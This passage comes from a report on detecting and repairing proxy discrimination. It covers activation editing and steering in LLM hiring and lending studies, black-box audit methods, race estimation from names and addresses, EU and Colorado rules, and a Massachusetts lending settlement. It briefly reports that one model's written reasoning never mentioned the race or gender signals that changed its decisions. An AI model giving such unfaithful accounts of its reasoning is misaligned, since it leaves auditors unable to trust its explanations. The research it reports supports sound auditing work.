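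Their alternative removes only the differences between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis. In the example, it would leave the first activation unchanged. The method recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost when LEACE was applied. It treats the diagnosis much like a resolving variable in the causal account, so someone first has to decide that the diagnosis is an acceptable route for information about Z.

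### Names and colleges in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview candidates, using 111 real IT résumés. They varied only the candidate's name, which signalled race and sex, and tried four instructions not to discriminate. With a short prompt, the four open models showed gaps in interview rates of less than 2%. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, gaps reached 12%. These gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

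In a second test, the researchers used anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, so removing names would not have been enough.

The models' written reasoning did not help detect any of this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender.

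Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open models:

1. They ran each model on synthetic scenarios involving people of different races and sexes, and averaged the activations for each group, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each component by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u for race and another for sex.
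3. They found the midpoint between the groups along each direction, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. When the model read a résumé, they replaced its activations v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

With a single direction, v′·u equals b for every candidate. The repair algorithm for decision trees uses the same idea. The researchers applied the edit for race and sex together, in every layer and at every token (a word or part of a word).

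The gaps were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two of the models but by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

The college result is good evidence of proxy use in a language model. Karvonen and Marks took the directions from a separate dataset that signalled race and sex openly, yet fixing the models' values on those directions removed most of the colleges' effect. The colleges therefore seem to have affected decisions through much the same internal information as explicit signals of race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region. Editing every layer also cannot show where in the model the effect arose.

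Larger tests have since found a similar preference. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, with each candidate's attributes stated openly. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often. In ten before-and-after comparisons of models, this training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled candidates.

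Part of this increase is less alarming because the training made the models respond more to the whole application. Before the training, they barely responded to qualifications either, and the training increased the weight of each qualification by 235% to 352%. That does not explain why disability counted against candidates. Wang and colleagues found that the open training data for one model family mentioned disability less than race or gender, and that training had shifted the model's internal response to disability in a less favourable direction.

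### Equal approvals with race encoded inside

A model can treat groups equally while still encoding race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name. The model approved 27.1% of applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with white names. The average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

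To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by a number α and added it to the model's activations for individual applicants, a technique called steering. They steered 32 approved applications with white names towards the average for Black names. In the middle layers, an α of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Steering applications with Black names towards the white average had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, steering worked better on applications with Black names.

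This shows that the information can affect decisions, but not that it normally does, because an α of 40 is 40 times the average difference between real applicants. In the unedited model, changing the name reversed the decision for 22 of the 1,500 pairs, or about 1.5%, with 12 approved only with the white name and 10 only with the Black name. Datta and colleagues define influence using values that real people have, so this much smaller figure is closer to measuring influence in their sense. An auditor should count reversals because those in opposite directions cancel out in the approval rates, which here differed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

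As a control, the researchers steered with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But these differences were also much smaller, so the same α produced a smaller change, and the control cannot fully separate the effect of race from the effect of a larger change. Even so, the main result matters to a lender that plans to modify the model or its prompt, because the approval rates may not remain equal afterward.

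### What a model infers about its user

Language models also form a representation of the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) had users state their demographics at the start of a conversation and tested whether models retained the information. At the end, every model still assigned the highest probability to the user's own socioeconomic group at least 99% of the time. For gender, the figure fell to 69% in one model.

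Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a model's internal estimate of how expert the user is. They averaged the model's activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" and, separately, for sentences by self-described experts, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A user's expertise score is the position of the model's activations along that direction. They then asked three open models questions about 20 professions and added a remark about the user's race, gender or income.

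The remarks shifted the expertise score differently across models. Gemma-2-2B, for instance, gave higher scores to users who described themselves as white or Black than to Hispanic or Asian users. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour miss hidden biases. Their evidence is less clear for race and gender than for income, because they report in a figure caption that they saw no significant differences for these two attributes.

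In a hiring task, they steered the models along the same direction. The table shows the percentage of candidates that each model would hire:

| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

The expertise score can affect decisions, but it may not be a proxy for race. An employer has good reason to consider expertise, and if race shifted the score only slightly, the score would still be a poor predictor of race. A search for strong proxies would therefore not flag it, even if the shift kept some candidates from getting an interview. To find out whether the shift has that effect, researchers would have to steer the score by the amount that a candidate's race actually shifts it.

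### What could serve as a witness

A direction in one layer can serve as the intermediate computation, and the later layers as the rest of the program. A probe or a comparison of group averages then measures the direction's association with Z. The closest match to Datta and colleagues' definition of influence would be to give each applicant another random applicant's value on the direction, leave the other activations unchanged, and count how often the decision changes. Researchers already make similar swaps, called interchange interventions. Fixing the value at a midpoint, as Karvonen and Marks did, is closer to repair than to this measurement, and steering can push activations far outside the range that real applicants would produce.

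Unlike the search of decision trees, these methods are not guaranteed to find every proxy. Researchers find a direction by comparing groups they have already labelled, so they can miss other directions that carry the same information. The information may also be split between tokens. Suppose one token's activations contain a coin toss and another's contain the scrambled record of pregnancy from the earlier proof. Neither reveals pregnancy alone, so erasing pregnancy information from each token separately would remove nothing, and a later layer could still combine the two to recover it.

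The match is weakest for the witness, because a direction is a list of hundreds or thousands of weights that a compliance team cannot interpret. Tripathy and Buckmann tried to break the mortgage model's activations into readable features with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation with a small number of features. They found no feature that represented race, perhaps because the model spreads it over many features or because their autoencoders were too small.

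A reviewer could instead look at pairs of applications whose outcomes change when the direction's value changes, such as two résumés that differ only in whether they list the Howard or the Georgetown alumni network. This would show how the direction affects outcomes, but not everything it encodes. Unlike the witness in the school example, which listed study time and the father's education separately, a direction has no labelled parts. The reviewer cannot tell how much of a "race direction" reflects race and how much reflects a college's prestige, and may have to accept or reject both together.

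## Auditing from outside and auditing without protected data

Searching a decision tree and editing a network's activations both require access to the model. Applicants, journalists and many regulators see only its decisions, and they often don't know which people belong to the protected group. Some operators also don't want to be audited. An auditor can still learn something in each of these situations, but less than the formal theory implies.

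### Testing a model without seeing inside it

Datta and colleagues distinguish two weaker kinds of access. An auditor with experimental access can choose some inputs and see how the system responds. An auditor with observational access has only records of past cases.

The simplest experiment changes only the protected information. If a website's content varies from minute to minute, the auditor has to create many simulated users, randomly assign them to two groups that differ only in, say, stated gender, and compare what the groups see. Datta and colleagues cite research showing that gender affected which job advertisements people saw.

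If the system never reads the gender field, the auditor can instead change a suspected proxy, such as a postcode. If the model computes the proxy from several inputs, the auditor has to guess the right combination.

The masked retailer's program has only eight combinations of purchase and reading habit, so an auditor could learn every decision it makes with eight queries. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion combinations. For such a model, an auditor can instead train a copy on a sample of its decisions and search the copy for witnesses, much as Yeom and colleagues did for Chicago's list. Any witness found this way is a step in the copy, and the original may reach the same decisions without that step.

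Observational methods look for associations between outcomes and the protected attribute. FairTest, a tool by Tramèr and colleagues, also searches for them within subgroups, so it can detect some masked use, but not all. Suppose the retailer reverses its rule for customers who read advertisements or shop at weekends, but not both. If half of customers have each habit and the two habits are unrelated, a search that splits customers by one habit at a time will find no association with pregnancy.

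Searching more subgroups also produces more chance findings. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are 760 subgroups defined by two of them, and about 38 will show an association by chance at the usual 5% level.

An association in outcomes also doesn't show what caused it. Datta and colleagues give three reasons why the cause matters: it is part of the legal argument, a defence of business necessity depends on it, and it suggests how to repair the model.

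Adler and colleagues proposed a method that gets closer to the cause. The auditor obscures the traces of the protected attribute in the data, runs the model on the altered data and measures how much accuracy it loses. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has had a bank account for at least six years. Four women have had accounts for 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, and four men for 4, 6, 8 and 10. The auditor pairs the women and men in order of account length and gives both people in each pair the average of their two values. Both groups now have the values 3, 5, 7 and 9, so account length no longer reveals anything about a customer's sex.

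Before the change, the lender approves two women and three men. Afterwards it approves two of each, because the man with six years now has five. If all the original decisions were correct, accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5%, and this drop of 12.5 percentage points is the estimate of sex's indirect influence. The auditor must be able to run the model but doesn't need to see its internal workings. However, the method assumes that the chosen algorithm can learn how the attribute is related to the other data. If it misses a complicated relationship, some traces of the attribute will remain.

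Measuring accuracy can also fail to reveal that a program depends on pregnancy. The masked retailer selects the right customers among people who read advertisements and exactly the wrong ones among everyone else, so its accuracy at finding pregnant customers is 50% both before and after the auditor obscures pregnancy. Counting changed advertisements would reveal the dependence, but if the auditor obscures pregnancy by replacing every purchase with a random one, half of the harmless program's advertisements will change too.

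| Method | Explicit use | Use of an inferred fact | Masked use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the protected field | Yes | No | No, unless the program reads that field |
| Compare outcomes between groups | Yes, if outcomes differ | Yes, if outcomes differ | No |
| Search subgroups | Yes, if outcomes differ | Yes, if outcomes differ | Only if the search includes the right subgroup |
| Obscure the attribute and measure accuracy | Usually | Usually | Not in the retailer's case |

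None of these methods produces a witness, meaning the specific part of the system that acts as a proxy. A reviewer may learn that a lender's decisions depend on something related to race, but not whether it is income or a list of neighbourhoods. The reviewer would probably judge those two cases differently.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Most of these tests require the auditor to know who belongs to the protected group. US lenders often estimate race from surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). A newer version, BIFSG, adds the first name.

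Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 100,000 other people. Living there is three times as common among Black people, so the odds become 0.67 × 3 = 2, a probability of 67%. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people, the odds double to 4 and the probability rises to 80%. Multiplying the odds assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is false where, for instance, families with the same surname live near each other.

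Sharma notes that estimated labels can bias measurements of the differences between groups, in a direction that depends on how the lender makes decisions. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants live in two areas, East and West. 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white applicants live in East, and the rest live in West. An auditor who knows only addresses gives everyone in East an 80% probability of being Black and everyone in West a 20% probability.

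One lender ignores race and approves 50% of applicants in East and 80% in West. Another ignores addresses and approves 56% of Black applicants and 74% of white applicants. In both cases, the true gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants is 18 percentage points. The auditor can label each applicant with their more likely race, or count each applicant partly in both groups, according to the probability that they belong to each.

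| How the lender decides | True gap | Gap using the more likely race | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| By area | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| By race | 18 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Labelling exaggerates the gap for the lender that uses addresses, because the labels only record where applicants live. Both methods understate the gap for the lender that uses race itself, and using probabilities misses almost two-thirds of it. The auditor can't tell from the estimates which row applies. The second lender approves 59.6% of applicants in East and 70.4% in West, and a lender that ignored race could have the same rates. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need the actual race of at least a sample of applicants.

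### Permission to hold the protected fact

An audit can therefore require someone to infer the facts that a rule protects. Datta and colleagues argue that an auditor's purpose justifies this, citing affirmative action, search engines that infer a risk of suicide to show people information about prevention, and research on detecting disease early from search logs. They also think it is justified to expect operators to help with the inferences an audit needs.

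Those two examples are easier to accept than an audit because they can help the person whose data is analysed, while an audit may help only other members of the group. The argument also depends on the data staying with the auditor. That restriction is at least easier to enforce than a ban on proxies, because the protected fact is in a labelled column and tools like Microsoft's Grok can track where labelled data goes.

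EU law now lets more organisations process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, within limits. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already allowed this for developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, added Article 4a to the Act, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. This change is separate from the proposed GDPR changes, which were still under negotiation in late 2026.

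The processing must be strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, which the Council and the Parliament tightened. An organisation also has to meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation protects the data with measures such as pseudonymisation.
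- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties complicates outside audits. Read literally, it would prevent a company from sending an independent auditor its records of applicants' ethnicity. The auditor might have to give the company a test to run and rely on the results. It is less clear whether a contractor working under the company's control would count as another party.

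The EU's Court of Justice reads the special categories broadly, so estimating ethnicity instead of asking for it would probably not avoid the conditions. Sex and age are not special categories, so an audit for those does not need this exception. Pregnancy is health data, but a retailer checking for a pregnancy proxy would have to show that it was looking for "bias", which the AI Act does not define. Article 4a permits but does not require these checks for systems that are not high-risk. The main duties for high-risk systems, including checks for bias in training data, apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

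*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) reports two criticisms of the earlier version of the permission. Companies could use bias correction as a pretext for processing sensitive data, and it is hard to tell when a bias has been corrected if monitoring never stops. Both criticisms also apply to Article 4a, since it keeps the same safeguards and covers many more organisations.

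### When the operator does not cooperate

Reading the program guarantees much less if the operator is trying to evade detection. The search covers only the steps written in the program, and the operator can remove a revealing step without changing any decision, as when the masked program was rewritten as a list.

Unlike a search of a model's text, a test of its behaviour gives the same results if an operator rewrites the model without changing any of its decisions. Behavioural tests can miss masked use, but they are a useful second check on a model that passes a text search.

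An operator could also give the auditor a different model from the one it uses. The auditor can check for this by running the supplied model on past cases and comparing its outputs with the real decisions. If the two models disagree in 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. The operator must not be able to choose the sample, so the auditor needs complete records or decisions collected from the people affected.

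The law can require a company to keep those records. With the training data and code, an auditor can retrain the model and check whether the result resembles the one the company supplied. This makes it harder to rewrite a model just before an audit, and penalties for false statements also discourage managers from trying. These measures don't restore the formal guarantee, because a company could still design its training process to avoid recognisable proxies, but it would have to plan the evasion earlier and would leave more evidence of it.

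### Colorado's rules for insurers

Colorado has imposed some of these duties on insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers "external" consumer data (such as credit scores, purchasing habits, education and home ownership) and models that use it. The original rules took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the amended version extended them to car insurers and health plans from 15 October 2025.

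Insurers must have a system for detecting and correcting any unfair racial discrimination that results from their use of such data. They must keep an inventory of their data sources and models, including past versions, and explain any significant changes. An insurer remains responsible for models it buys, but the vendor can send documents directly to the regulator, which may help when the vendor wants to keep them from its customers. An insurer's officer must sign an annual report attesting to compliance or submit a plan to correct the problems. Penalties include fines and loss of the insurer's licence.

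The regulation relies on statistical tests that the Colorado Division of Insurance was supposed to set separately. The Division's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, released in September 2023 for life insurance, had sections on estimating race and ethnicity and on testing approvals, premiums and individual variables. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) objected that requiring BIFSG would introduce "a significant error rate", and noted that the Division had not updated the draft.

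The Division had still not adopted the tests in June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, it reissued guidance on 10 June that lets insurers omit the description of their testing from annual reports until it adopts the tests. Car and health insurers' first full compliance reports, due three weeks later, had to describe how the companies supervise their models, but not whether any test had found discrimination. The rules give the regulator access to much of what an auditor would need, but so far they don't provide a common way to measure the result.

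### A student lender in Massachusetts

A state investigation can go further than an outside audit because the state can demand documents. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. The Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies.

Earnest's refinancing model scored each applicant, and a higher score meant a better interest rate. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The state alleged that this input made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, and that until June 2023 the company had automatically rejected applicants without at least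 a green card.

In the formal theory, the default rate would be a simple witness, a single input with its own subscore in the model. But the state did not have to show that the rate met a threshold for association. It alleged unequal outcomes in violation of both federal credit law and the state's consumer protection law.

The investigation also found a problem that testing only the lender's decisions could miss. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the rejection. According to the state, Earnest's staff chose these reasons from a menu that sometimes left out some of the educational inputs, and they picked another reason if the real one was missing. An applicant rejected partly because of their college might therefore never have learned that it mattered.

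Earnest agreed to stop using the default rate and a college's rank as inputs. The agreement does not ban degree type, another educational input the state mentioned, or other variables that might replace the two it names. As the census experiment showed, retraining can bring in a new proxy. The main protection against this is that Earnest must test its models for fair lending every year and after events such as a model update. Earnest must also keep an inventory of its models' training data, algorithms and parameters, and give the state raw data about Massachusetts customers on request.

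The settlement required Earnest to send its first compliance report to the Attorney General by about the middle of 2026, and annual reports for three years after that. The Attorney General must keep Earnest's confidential information private, so borrowers have to rely on the state to check whether the new models treat them any better.
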